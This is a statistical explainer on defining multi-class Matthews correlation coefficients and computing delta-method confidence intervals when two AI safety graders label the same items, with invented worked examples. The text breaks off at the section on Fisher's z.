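# Confidence intervals for multi-class MCC when two safety classifiers or AI graders score the same items

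## What is being compared when two graders label the same items?

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely one set of labels follows another, on a scale from −1 to 1. AI safety researchers can use it to score a grader, which is any system that gives each item, such as a prompt or a chatbot's reply, one label from a fixed list. When two graders label the same few hundred items, one nearly always scores higher, but some or all of the difference may be due to which items happened to be in the test. A confidence interval puts a range around that difference. Calculating one for MCC takes some care because MCC is not a simple average over items and has several versions when there are three or more labels.

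### What graders do, and why two labels are often too few

Some graders are classifiers trained for the job. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes these "guardrail models" as filters that check user prompts and model responses in real time. Others are general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes the approach's popularity to how flexibly evaluators can specify the task. Mistakes by either kind of grader can affect developers' decisions. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that developers use the violation rates graders produce to compare models and make release decisions.

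Most safety evaluations sort items into safe and unsafe, but organisations draw that line in different places. Qwen3Guard, a family of guardrail models, therefore has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. To compare it with two-label systems, the Qwen Team counted controversial items as unsafe in "strict" mode and as safe in "loose" mode. They reported F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. With the same labels from the mid-sized model, F1 on the ToxicChat prompts was 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis prompts, it was 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode.

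Other graders give still more detail. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists guard models that add a risk category or a numerical safety score to the verdict, and the AI judges in *Chain of Risk* (2026) rate severity from 1 to 5. Researchers often discard this detail when they compare systems. *UniGuard* (2026), for instance, maps every rival model's labels to safe or unsafe before scoring. With a multi-class measure, researchers don't have to decide how to reduce the labels to two classes.

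Scoring a grader requires reference labels, the labels that count as correct. These usually come from people and are expensive, so test sets tend to be small. *Chain of Risk* checked its judges against human labels on 80 examples. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of chatbots in mental-health counselling, had two experts judge its samples and was left with about 90 usable items per expert. For now, we assume the reference labels are correct.

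### The confusion matrix and the two-class MCC

A confusion matrix counts the items that received each combination of grader label and reference label. With two labels, it has four cells. If "unsafe" is the positive class, true positives (TP) are unsafe items that the grader flagged, false negatives (FN) are unsafe items that it missed, false positives (FP) are safe items that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are safe items that it did not flag. Accuracy is the share of items that the grader labeled correctly, (TP + TN)/n, where n is the number of items.

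Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. A strict judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while a more lenient judge caught 47 and raised 69. The lenient judge was more accurate (0.90 versus 0.85), but a judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.917.

The MCC uses all four cells. Write F = TP + FP for the number of items that the grader flagged, and U = TP + FN for the number that really are unsafe. Then

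$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{F\,(n-F)\,U\,(n-U)}}$$

For two classes, MCC is the Pearson correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, the grader's verdicts and the reference labels. It equals 1 when every label matches and −1 when every label is wrong, and it averages 0 for a grader that labels by coin toss. The biochemist Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to compare predicted with observed protein structures. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over accuracy because a grader gets a high MCC only by labelling most of the positive items and most of the negative items correctly. A grader that never flags anything has no true or false positives, so the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman set the value to 0 in that case because the formula tends to 0 as those two counts approach 0.

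*MHSafeEval* reports a similar result with a different chance-corrected measure, Cohen's kappa. Its AI grader matched the experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of items, which the paper calls "strong alignment". But kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that two raters labelling at random, one using each label as often as the grader did and the other as often as the experts did, would have agreed on more than 60% of the items.

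For the two judges with 83 violations, MCC is nearly tied, at 0.43 for the strict judge and 0.42 for the lenient one, although one judge is clearly more accurate. Collot and colleagues prefer a third measure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of violations and of non-violations that a judge labels correctly. It is higher for the strict judge, at 0.81 to 0.75. Their reason applies specifically to comparing two models' violation rates. If a judge flags a share TPR of violations and a share FPR of non-violations, the difference it measures between the models is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as that factor. Their simulation of 100,000 judge selections supports balanced accuracy over accuracy and two forms of F1, but it did not include MCC.

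MCC depends on how common the positive class is, as Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) note in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*. A grader that labels 90% of unsafe items and 90% of safe items correctly has an MCC of 0.80 when the classes are equal, but 0.50 when only 5% of items are unsafe. MCC values from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. Two graders that label the same items face the same mix of classes, so this problem does not affect the comparison, but the result applies only to that mix. Plain MCC also does not account for whether a miss is worse than a false alarm, which it often is in safety work. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) describes this limitation for language models that screen papers for literature reviews.

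### Why a gap may be chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, criticizes a "highest number is best" habit in language-model testing and suggests treating the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of items the tester could have used. The score on the test is then an estimate of the true score, which is the score on that whole population, and a second draw would give a different estimate.

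The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of items to another. For accuracy p on n independent items, it is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If many testers each drew their own items and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score. The actual percentage is the method's coverage, which can fall below 95% with small samples.

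The intervals are wide at the usual test sizes. HumanEval, a well-known coding test, has 164 questions. In Miller's hypothetical example, two models score 83.6% and 86.7% on it, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −7.2 to +1.0 percentage points, so either model could be better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that, with one answer per question, two typical models need to be about 8 points apart on this test for the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

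Whether this matters depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards institute's guidance on AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe. Someone choosing a safety grader needs to know about accuracy on the wider universe, because the grader will be used on items that nobody has labelled yet.

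### Four hundred items and two graders

In a paired design, both graders label the same items, so each item has a label from grader A, a label from grader B and a reference label. The joint table counts the items with each combination of these labels. With three possible classes, it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. Here is an invented example with 400 items.

| Reference label | Grader A's label | B: safe | B: borderline | B: harmful |
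|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe (200 items) | safe | 164 | 10 | 6 |
| | borderline | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| | harmful | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Borderline (100 items) | safe | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| | borderline | 10 | 64 | 6 |
| | harmful | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful (100 items) | safe | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | borderline | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| | harmful | 6 | 6 | 76 |

To build their intervals, Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, assume that the n items are independent draws. Each item has probability π_ijk of getting label i from A, label j from B and label k from the reference. The counts n_ijk then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends counting heads in coin tosses to more than two outcomes. The natural estimate of π_ijk is the observed share n_ijk/n.

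The model also gives the size of the errors in those shares. For any two different cells c and d,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi_c)=\frac{\pi_c(1-\pi_c)}{n},\qquad \text{Cov}(\hat\pi_c,\hat\pi_d)=-\frac{\pi_c\pi_d}{n}.$$

The covariance between any two cell shares is negative because each item falls in only one cell. The 164 items that all three sources label safe have a share of 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.025. The two safe items that A labeled harmful and B labeled safe have a share of 0.005, with a standard error of 0.0035, which is about 70% of the estimate. Every MCC in the comparison is a function of the cell shares, so its uncertainty comes entirely from theirs.

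The statistical model assumes that the graders are fixed, meaning that nobody tuned them on these 400 items. A grader can be a language model whose answers vary between runs, as long as it labels each item once and the randomness in each answer is independent of the randomness in the others. The model also treats the split of 200, 100 and 100 as a result of random sampling. If a tester had fixed those numbers in advance, the variance formula would be slightly different. Finally, the items must be independent, which they are not if, for example, several are rewordings of one prompt.

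### What two confusion matrices leave out

Adding up the joint table over B's labels gives A's confusion matrix, and adding up over A's labels gives B's.

| Grader's label | A: ref. safe | A: ref. borderline | A: ref. harmful | B: ref. safe | B: ref. borderline | B: ref. harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| safe | 180 | 14 | 6 | 170 | 20 | 10 |
| borderline | 14 | 80 | 6 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
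| harmful | 6 | 6 | 88 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

A labelled 348 items correctly, for an accuracy of 0.87, and B labelled 320 correctly, for an accuracy of 0.80. These matrices are enough to compute each grader's accuracy or MCC and an interval around it. For accuracy, A's 95% interval is 0.837 to 0.903 and B's is 0.761 to 0.839. The intervals just overlap, so a reader might conclude that the data cannot show which grader is more accurate.

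In the joint table of 400 items, both graders were right on 304, only A was right on 44, only B was right on 16, and both were wrong on 36. The 340 items where they were both right or both wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores. The other 60 put A ahead by 28 items, or 0.07. Miller's paired formula, which uses the difference in score on each item, gives this difference a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.107, which is entirely above zero. If the graders had labelled two separate sets of 400 items and got the same scores, the standard error would have been 0.026.

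The paired error is smaller because the graders tend to get the same items wrong. Both were wrong on 36 items, and they chose the same wrong label on all 36. If their mistakes were independent within each reference class, both would have been wrong on about 11 items. When a sample includes more items that both graders find hard, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little.

None of this can be recovered from the two confusion matrices. They show that A is right on 28 more items than B, but the number of items on which exactly one grader is right could be anywhere from 28 to 132. If it is 28, A is right on every item that B gets right, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.013. If it is 132, the graders are never wrong on the same item, and the standard error is 0.029. The standard error of a difference in MCC also depends on which labels the two graders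 give to the same item, so the two matrices aren't enough to compute it either.

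## How is MCC defined when there are more than two labels?

The two-class formula needs a positive and a negative class, so it cannot score a grader that chooses between safe, borderline and harmful. Researchers have extended it in several ways, and a published "multi-class MCC" may be any of them. The three versions that matter here are all built from the same proportions. Let r be the number of labels, and let π_ij be the share of items with label i from the grader and label j from the reference. Let a_i be the share of items that the grader labels i, and b_i the share whose reference label is i. Accuracy is Σπ_ii, the total share of items on the diagonal of the confusion matrix.

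### Macro MCC

The simplest extension treats one class as positive and everything else as negative, computes the two-class MCC, and repeats this for each class. In proportions, the MCC of class i is

$$\text{MCC}_i=\frac{\pi_{ii}-a_ib_i}{\sqrt{a_i(1-a_i)\,b_i(1-b_i)}}.$$

The numerator is the share of items on which the grader and the reference both give label i, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. Macro MCC is the average of the r class MCCs, with each class given the same weight however few items it contains. In the 400-item example, grader A's class MCCs are 0.80 for safe, 0.73 for borderline and 0.84 for harmful, which average 0.791. Grader B's are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.73, which average 0.678.

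### Micro MCC

Micro averaging pools the one-against-rest counts before applying the formula. Tamura and colleagues note that micro MCC has no universally accepted definition, but the name is usually understood to mean this pooling. Pooling removes nearly everything that distinguishes MCC from accuracy.

Write p for accuracy. The true positives, summed over classes, come to p. Each wrong label is a false positive for the class that the grader chose and a false negative for the class it should have chosen, so the false positives sum to 1 − p and so do the false negatives. Each item appears once in each of the r one-against-rest tables, so the four totals must add up to r, which leaves r − 2 + p for the true negatives. The numerator of the two-class formula becomes

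$$p(r-2+p)-(1-p)^2=rp-1.$$

Under the square root, two of the four factors equal 1 and the other two equal r − 1. Therefore

$$\text{micro MCC}=\frac{r\times\text{accuracy}-1}{r-1}.$$

With three labels, A's accuracy of 0.87 becomes a micro MCC of 0.805, and B's 0.80 becomes 0.70. The gap grows from 0.07 to 0.105, and any confidence interval for it scales by the same factor of 1.5. Micro MCC therefore gives no information beyond accuracy, and it misleads in the same way when one class is rare. With two labels, the formula gives 2p − 1, which doesn't generally equal the ordinary MCC.

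### R_K

Jan Gorodkin proposed the third version in 2004 for predictions of RNA structure, where predicted pairs go into an "unknown" category if the prediction is unreliable. In his summary on the website of RTH, a Danish centre for RNA research, he explains that people often forced such cases into two categories and lost information. Safety researchers do much the same when they count "controversial" items as safe or unsafe.

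R_K keeps the idea of a correlation. For each class, make one column of zeros and ones for the grader and another for the reference. The covariance of the two columns is π_ii − a_i b_i, and their variances are a_i(1 − a_i) and b_i(1 − b_i). Macro MCC computes a correlation for each class and then averages. R_K first adds up the covariances and the variances, and only then divides:

$$R_K=\frac{\sum_i\pi_{ii}-\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\left(1-\sum_i a_i^2\right)\left(1-\sum_i b_i^2\right)}}.$$

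In the 400-item example, both graders use the three labels in exactly the reference proportions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A's MCC is therefore (0.87 − 0.375)/0.625 = 0.792, and B's is 0.680. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) points out that the factor containing the b_i depends only on the dataset, so it is the same for every grader scored on that dataset.

With two labels, R_K and macro MCC both reduce to the ordinary MCC. Tamura and colleagues present R_K as an alternative "micro-averaged MCC", written miM*, so a paper that reports "micro MCC" without a formula could mean either R_K or rescaled accuracy. Gorodkin's general definition allows a different weight for each class, although his RTH software weights them equally.

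### How much the choice matters

For A and B, macro MCC and R_K are almost identical. They separate when a grader does badly on a rare class. One of the scenarios that Tamura and colleagues used in their simulations, their third, has these percentages:

| Grader's label | Ref. class 1 | Ref. class 2 | Ref. class 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| class 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| class 2 | 2 | 70 | 2 |
| class 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

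The grader labels 87% of items correctly, the same share as grader A. But it identifies only a third of the class 1 items, and most of the items it puts in class 1 belong to class 2. The class MCCs are 0.26, 0.71 and 0.80.

| | Accuracy | Macro MCC | Micro MCC | R_K | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader A | 0.870 | 0.791 | 0.805 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Grader B | 0.800 | 0.678 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
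| Scenario 3 | 0.870 | 0.588 | 0.805 | 0.672 | 0.670 |

This grader is as good as A by micro MCC, well below B by macro MCC (0.588), and just below B by R_K (0.672). Macro MCC and R_K differ here because of the weight on class 1, which is a third in macro MCC. R_K is not exactly a weighted average of class MCCs, but Stoica and Babu (2023) describe a similar coefficient that is, in *Pearson-Matthews correlation coefficients for binary and multinary classification and hypothesis testing*. In scenario 3 it and R_K agree to three decimals, and its weights are about 15%, 47% and 38%.

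The choice between R_K and macro MCC can also change a ranking on real data. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) compared seven programs that sort film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment. R_K ranks a support vector machine third and the FastText classifier fourth, while macro MCC swaps them.

Macro MCC gives the rare class the same weight as the others, which is useful in safety work, where the rare class is often the one that matters. It is also harder to estimate, since with three classes a third of the score may depend on a handful of items. I would rather see R_K reported with each class's MCC than an average that hides which class scored poorly.

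### R_K and Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa has the same numerator as R_K. Only the denominator differs:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_i\pi_{ii}-\sum_i a_ib_i}{1-\sum_i a_ib_i}.$$

If the grader's label shares match the reference shares, so that a_i = b_i for every class, both denominators become 1 − Σa_i² and the two measures are equal, which is why they agree for A and B. Otherwise R_K is at least as far from zero as kappa. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, states this inequality but justifies it by saying that Σa_i b_i is smaller than both Σa_i² and Σb_i², which is not always true. In scenario 3, Σa_i b_i is 0.606, Σa_i² is 0.589 and Σb_i² is 0.625. The inequality still holds because kappa's denominator is at least the arithmetic mean of 1 − Σa_i² and 1 − Σb_i², and R_K's denominator is their geometric mean, which cannot be larger than the arithmetic mean.

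So R_K penalizes a grader less than kappa does for using the labels in the wrong proportions. Opitz considers this a drawback of R_K, and finds kappa slightly easier to interpret because kappa's denominator is what a perfect grader would score above chance. The two metrics rank some systems differently in his data from a 2017 contest on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two official winners had a kappa of 0.465 and an R_K of 0.480, while the fifth-placed system scored 0.470 on both, so the winner ranks higher on R_K but lower on kappa. The winner labelled between 51% and 83% of each class correctly, and the fifth-placed system between 64% and 70%.

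But kappa is also flawed, because adding one more wrongly labelled item can raise it, even with two labels. In a four-item example from Gösgens and colleagues, adding a fifth item with a wrong label raises kappa from −0.50 to −0.43. This never happens with the two-class MCC, though it can with R_K.

### The score depends on the mix of classes

A's R_K of 0.792 comes from a test where half the items are safe. Real chatbot traffic may have a much larger share of safe items. If 98% of items were safe, 1% borderline and 1% harmful, and each grader kept the same error rates within each class, A's R_K would fall to 0.343 and B's to 0.255.

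Both graders label each class as accurately as before. A still labels 88% of harmful items correctly, and its overall accuracy rises to 0.899. But it also labels 3% of safe items "harmful", and there are now 98 safe items for each harmful one, so the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct falls from 88% to about 23%. Kappa falls further than R_K, to 0.236 for A, because A now labels 11.6% of items as borderline or harmful when only 2% are.

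A stays ahead of B here because it does better on every class. When graders make different trade-offs, their ranking can change with the mix of classes. In an invented example with two labels, the first grader catches 95% of unsafe items and flags 10% of safe ones, while the second catches 70% and flags 1%. If half of the items are unsafe, the first grader's MCC is 0.85 and the second's is 0.72. If 2% are unsafe, the first grader's MCC is 0.37 and the second's is 0.63. A narrow confidence interval around either difference would not correct for testing on a different mix from the one the graders will face in use.

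The test data should ideally have the same class mix as the data the grader will score in use. Opitz similarly recommends comparing the class distribution in the data with the one expected in the application. For a filter on user prompts, that means the share of harmful prompts in ordinary traffic. A grader that scores answers to deliberately provocative prompts will receive a much higher share of harmful items, and that share will change with the model under test.

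An evaluator doesn't need to collect a new test set to change the mix. If t_j is the target share of reference class j, replace every cell share by

$$\pi'_{ij}=\pi_{ij}\,\frac{t_j}{b_j}$$

and put the new shares into the formula for R_K, including new values of a_i and b_i. For the mix above, each safe item gets a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 and each borderline or harmful item a weight of 0.04. This works only if the items within each class resemble those the grader will meet. If the harmful items in the test are cruder than real ones, no set of weights will repair that.

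Reweighting also changes which items affect the result most. The 200 borderline and harmful items now count as 8, and A's score depends mainly on the 20 safe items it got wrong, which count as 39. The confidence interval has to take these weights into account.

When the target class mix is unknown, Opitz's "prevalence calibration" gives every class the same share. Under it, A scores 0.791 and B scores 0.677, almost the same as in the original test. But equal shares are a convention, and scores based on them are a poor guide to how a filter will perform on mostly harmless traffic. It would be more useful to report scores for two or three plausible mixes and publish the full confusion matrix, so that readers can compute scores for other mixes.

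### Is R_K a good measure?

Stoica and Babu mainly object that R_K can stay well above −1 when every label is wrong. Macro MCC has the same defect. If a grader labels a safe item harmful, it disagrees with the reference in the safe and harmful columns, but both have a zero in the borderline column, which counts as agreement. If the grader and the reference each use three labels equally often, a grader that is always wrong scores −0.5. With five labels, it scores −0.25. The lowest value also isn't fixed. Gösgens and colleagues give two four-item examples with no correct label, one scoring −0.5 and the other −0.6.

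Stoica and Babu propose new measures that remove most of the shared zeros. They recommend these over R_K because the new measures gave lower values to poor classifiers in tests on random five-class confusion matrices, 100,000 for each of seven patterns. One of the measures simplifies to the average over classes of precision plus recall, minus 1. (Precision is the share of items given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of a class that the grader finds.) Apart from a change of scale, this is the "symmetric balanced accuracy" that Gösgens and colleagues had already arrived at in a different way and recommended for multi-class problems.

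A grader that labels at random averages 0 on R_K for any number of labels, but on Stoica and Babu's measure it averages about −0.33 with three labels and −0.6 with five. A reader therefore has to know the number of labels to tell whether a score on the new measure beats guessing. I think a fixed score for chance is more useful than a fixed score for being wrong about everything, because a grader may well be no better than chance but is hardly ever wrong about every item. The new measure gives 0.720 for A and 0.567 for B, so their order is unchanged.

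A more worrying objection is that R_K can rise when a grader makes an additional mistake. Gösgens and colleagues show this with nine items, one in class 1, seven in class 2 and one in class 3. The grader labels the class 1 and class 3 items correctly but puts six of the seven class 2 items in class 1. Its R_K is 0.400. If it also puts the seventh there, R_K rises to 0.411, because the grader now uses only two labels and the denominator shrinks proportionally more than the numerator. Macro MCC falls from 0.459 to 0.375 if class 2, which the grader no longer uses, counts as 0.

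This problem arises only with an unusual grader that gives a rare label to most of the items. When a grader's label shares match the reference shares and R_K is above zero, as for A and B, replacing a correct label with a wrong one lowers R_K. An evaluator can check for the problem by comparing the a_i with the b_i.

Some objections apply to MCC even with two labels. Stoica and Babu describe a test of 1,000 items, four of them in the rare class. The classifier finds one of the four and raises three false alarms. Accuracy is 0.99 and MCC is 0.25, which they consider too generous for a classifier that missed three quarters of the rare class. Another of their measures gives −0.36. Yet a classifier that picked four items at random would find only 0.016 rare items on average, so a positive correlation is a fair description. Whether finding one in four is good enough is a separate question, which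 can be judged directly from recall. Fabrizio Sebastiani's older objection, from 2015, rests largely on cases where the formula gives 0/0. Gösgens and colleagues reply that setting the value to 0 in those cases, as Chicco and Jurman do, removes most of the difficulty.

More broadly, researchers disagree about whether one measure should be the default. Chicco and Jurman want all scientific fields to prefer MCC to accuracy and F1 for two-class problems. Opitz does not pick a best measure and suggests reporting complementary ones. Gösgens and colleagues proved that even with two classes, no measure can have three desirable properties at once: rising whenever a wrong label is corrected, having the same expected value for all random labelling, and behaving like a distance. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) separates such mathematical properties from the requirements of the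 specific problem. For a safety grader, those requirements include accounting for how serious it is to miss a harmful item, which MCC does not do.

### Severity labels have an order

The labels safe, borderline and harmful are ordered, but macro MCC, micro MCC and R_K don't use that order. Calling a harmful item borderline lowers the score as much as calling it safe, apart from small effects of how common each label is.

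This can hide differences between graders. For example, two more invented graders label the same 400 items. Each gets 348 right and uses the labels in the reference proportions, so R_K is 0.792 for both.

| | Grader C | Grader D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe labelled borderline | 14 | 6 |
| Borderline labelled safe | 14 | 6 |
| Borderline labelled harmful | 12 | 0 |
| Harmful labelled borderline | 12 | 0 |
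| Safe labelled harmful | 0 | 20 |
| Harmful labelled safe | 0 | 20 |
| Macro MCC | 0.784 | 0.798 |
| R_K | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Correlation with labels scored 0, 1, 2 | 0.905 | 0.687 |

C is never wrong by more than one step. D labels a fifth of the harmful items safe, yet its macro MCC is slightly higher than C's. Pearson correlation, with the labels scored 0, 1 and 2, separates the two clearly.

Ignoring the order of the labels also has a statistical drawback. Tamura and colleagues, who assume unordered classes throughout, suggest that a measure using the order might detect differences that theirs miss, and they leave its development to future work. Such a measure is hard to define because somebody has to decide how far apart the labels are. Scoring safe, borderline and harmful as 0, 1 and 2 makes the two steps equal, which a safety team may not accept. Spearman's rank correlation, which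 *Evaluation* (2020) mentions for rating scales, avoids choosing scores by hand but takes the spacing from how common each label is. *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing between correlation methods, warns that for ordered categories the choice of method materially changes the reported value. An evaluator who wants to use the order should therefore fix the scores before seeing the results.

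## How does the delta method give an interval for one grader's MCC?

Accuracy has a simple standard error because it is an average of item scores, each 1 or 0, and the spread of those scores determines how much the average varies between samples. R_K has no such item scores, since one wrong label changes both its numerator and its denominator. The delta method instead finds an average over items that closely approximates R_K when the sample is large. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (Zepeda-Tello, Schomaker and colleagues, 2022) explains the general technique, and Tamura and colleagues apply it to macro MCC, micro MCC and R_K.

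### From cell shares to a standard error

A single grader's confusion matrix has r² cells, so nine for three labels. Put the true cell shares π_ij in one long column, π. The covariance matrix of the estimated shares is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

The matrix diag(π) has the shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ππᵀ has the product π_c π_d in row c and column d. Their difference, diag(π) − ππᵀ, has the multinomial variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

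Now let A_ij be the derivative of the MCC with respect to π_ij, which is the rate at which the score changes as that share grows. (The letter has nothing to do with grader A.) With a large sample the estimated shares lie close to the true ones, and over a short distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line. This gives the first-order expansion

$$\widehat{\text{MCC}}-\text{MCC}\approx\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(\hat\pi_{ij}-\pi_{ij}).$$

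The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the errors in the shares. To get its variance, put the weights on both sides of the covariance matrix:

$$\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{MCC}})\approx\frac{1}{n}A^{\mathsf T}\left(\text{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\mathsf T}\right)A=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}A_{ij}^2-\Big(\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}A_{ij}\Big)^2\right].$$

The square bracket is the variance of A_ij across items, written as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. To estimate the standard error, an evaluator gives every item the A_ij of its cell, takes the standard deviation of those values and divides by √n. The calculation uses the observed shares because the true ones are unknown. By the central limit theorem, the weighted sum is approximately normal in large samples, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

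### The derivative of R_K

Write D_a = 1 − Σa_k² and D_b = 1 − Σb_k², so that R_K is the numerator Σπ_kk − Σa_k b_k divided by √(D_a D_b). Suppose π_ij grows by a tiny amount while the other cells stay put. The grader's share a_i and the reference share b_j both grow by that amount. Σπ_kk grows only if the label is correct, meaning i = j. Σa_k b_k grows at rate b_i, because a_i went up, plus a_j, because b_j went up. The numerator therefore changes at the rate 1(i=j) − b_i − a_j, where 1(i=j) is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. D_a falls at the rate 2a_i and D_b at the rate 2b_j. Putting these into the rule for differentiating a quotient gives

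$$A_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf 1(i=j)-b_i-a_j}{\sqrt{D_aD_b}}+R_K\left(\frac{a_i}{D_a}+\frac{b_j}{D_b}\right).$$

We can treat each cell's share as if it could grow by itself, even though the shares must add up to 1, without affecting the variance. The variance depends only on the spread of the A_ij, and adding the same constant to all of them does not change their spread.

Two correct formulas for the same MCC can have different derivatives. The two-class derivatives in Itaya and colleagues always average to zero over the items, so the squared mean in the variance formula is zero. The R_K derivatives generally don't, and for grader A, code that used them but left out the squared mean would give a standard error of 0.063, more than twice the correct value.

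### Grader A's interval

Grader A uses the labels in the reference proportions (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25), so D_a and D_b are both 0.625. With R_K = 0.792, the derivative simplifies to

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf 1(i=j)-0.208\,(a_i+a_j)}{0.625}.$$

A safe item that A labelled safe gets (1 − 0.208)/0.625 = 1.267. The nine cells produce only four different values:

| Items | Number | A_ij | A_ij minus the mean | Share of variance |
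|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe, labelled correctly | 180 | 1.267 | 0.125 | 2.4% |
| Borderline or harmful, labelled correctly | 168 | 1.434 | 0.291 | 12.4% |
| Safe confused with another label, either way round | 40 | −0.250 | −1.392 | 67.3% |
| Borderline confused with harmful, either way round | 12 | −0.166 | −1.309 | 17.9% |

The mean of the A_ij over the 400 items is 1.1424 and the mean of their squares is 1.5929. The variance term is 1.5929 − 1.1424² = 0.2878, and the standard error is √(0.2878/400) = 0.0268. The 95% interval for A's R_K runs from 0.739 to 0.845.

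Subtracting the mean from each item contribution A_ij gives the influence function, which Zepeda-Tello and colleagues interpret as the rate at which an estimate moves towards a new observation. Adding one more safe item that A labels harmful should lower R_K by about 1.392/401, or 0.0035. Recomputing R_K from the enlarged table gives 0.7885, a fall of 0.0035. Adding an item to each cell in turn and comparing the change in R_K with the formula is also a good way to test code.

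Correct labels on borderline and harmful items raise the score more than correct labels on safe ones, because a random match is less likely in a rarer class. But 85% of the variance comes from A's 52 wrong labels, which are 13% of the items.

### Micro and macro MCC

For micro MCC, the derivative is r/(r − 1) for every correct label and 0 for every wrong one. With p for accuracy, the variance is

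$$\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{micro MCC}})\approx\left(\frac{r}{r-1}\right)^2\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This is the variance of accuracy multiplied by a constant. Grader A's micro MCC is 0.805, with a standard error of 0.0252 and an interval from 0.756 to 0.854.

Macro MCC takes more work because every item affects all r of the class MCCs. For a single class, take the grader's column of zeros and ones, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. Call an item's value in this standardised column x, and its value in the reference's standardised column y. *An asymptotically optimal transform of Pearson's correlation statistic* (2019) gives the linear part of a correlation between standardised variables. For class k, it makes the item's contribution

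$$xy-\frac{\text{MCC}_k}{2}\left(x^2+y^2\right),$$

which already has mean zero. The item's contribution to macro MCC is the average of its r class contributions, and the variance is the spread of that average. Averaging the r separate variances instead would be wrong, because one mistake lowers the MCCs of two classes at once. Grader A's macro MCC of 0.791 has a standard error of 0.0269, almost the same as R_K's.

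The two measures differ more when a class is rare. In Tamura and colleagues' scenario 3, class 1 holds 6% of the items. The scenario has the same cells as a worked example in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), but with the grader and the reference swapped. In that example, 100 items give an accuracy of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.034. The standard error of macro-averaged F1 is nearly twice as large, at 0.065.

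For 100 items from scenario 3, the formulas above give a standard error of 0.079 for R_K and 0.085 for macro MCC. These are similar, but the two class 1 items that the grader labelled correctly account for 42% of the variance of macro MCC and only 5% of the variance of R_K. One more such item would raise macro MCC by 0.034 and R_K by 0.012. The standard error of macro MCC is itself an estimate, and here it depends heavily on a cell with only two items.

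### An interval for a different class mix

Item contributions also give an interval for a score reweighted to match real traffic. Let t_j again be the target share of reference class j, treated as a known number, and let A′_ij be the derivative of R_K at the reweighted shares. The contribution of an item becomes

$$\frac{t_j}{b_j}\left(A'_{ij}-\bar A'_j\right),$$

where Ā′_j is the mean of A′ over the items in class j. Subtracting the class mean reflects the fact that the class mix is no longer something the sample has to estimate.

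With 98% safe items, 1% borderline and 1% harmful, A's R_K is 0.343, with a standard error of 0.036 and an interval from 0.274 to 0.413. Relative to the score, the standard error is about three times as large as in the original test, even though the 400 items are the same. The 20 safe items that A got wrong account for 84% of the variance.

### Fisher's z

The interval from 0.739 to 0.845 is symmetric, but MCC estimates are not distributed symmetrically around the true value. An MCC cannot exceed 1, so when the true value is 0.95, an estimate can be at most 0.05 too high but may be much more than 0.05 too low. Mistakes also supply most of the variance, so a sample that happens to contain few mistakes produces both a high score and a small standard error. The simple interval is therefore likely to be too short when the estimate is too high.

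Fisher's z stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

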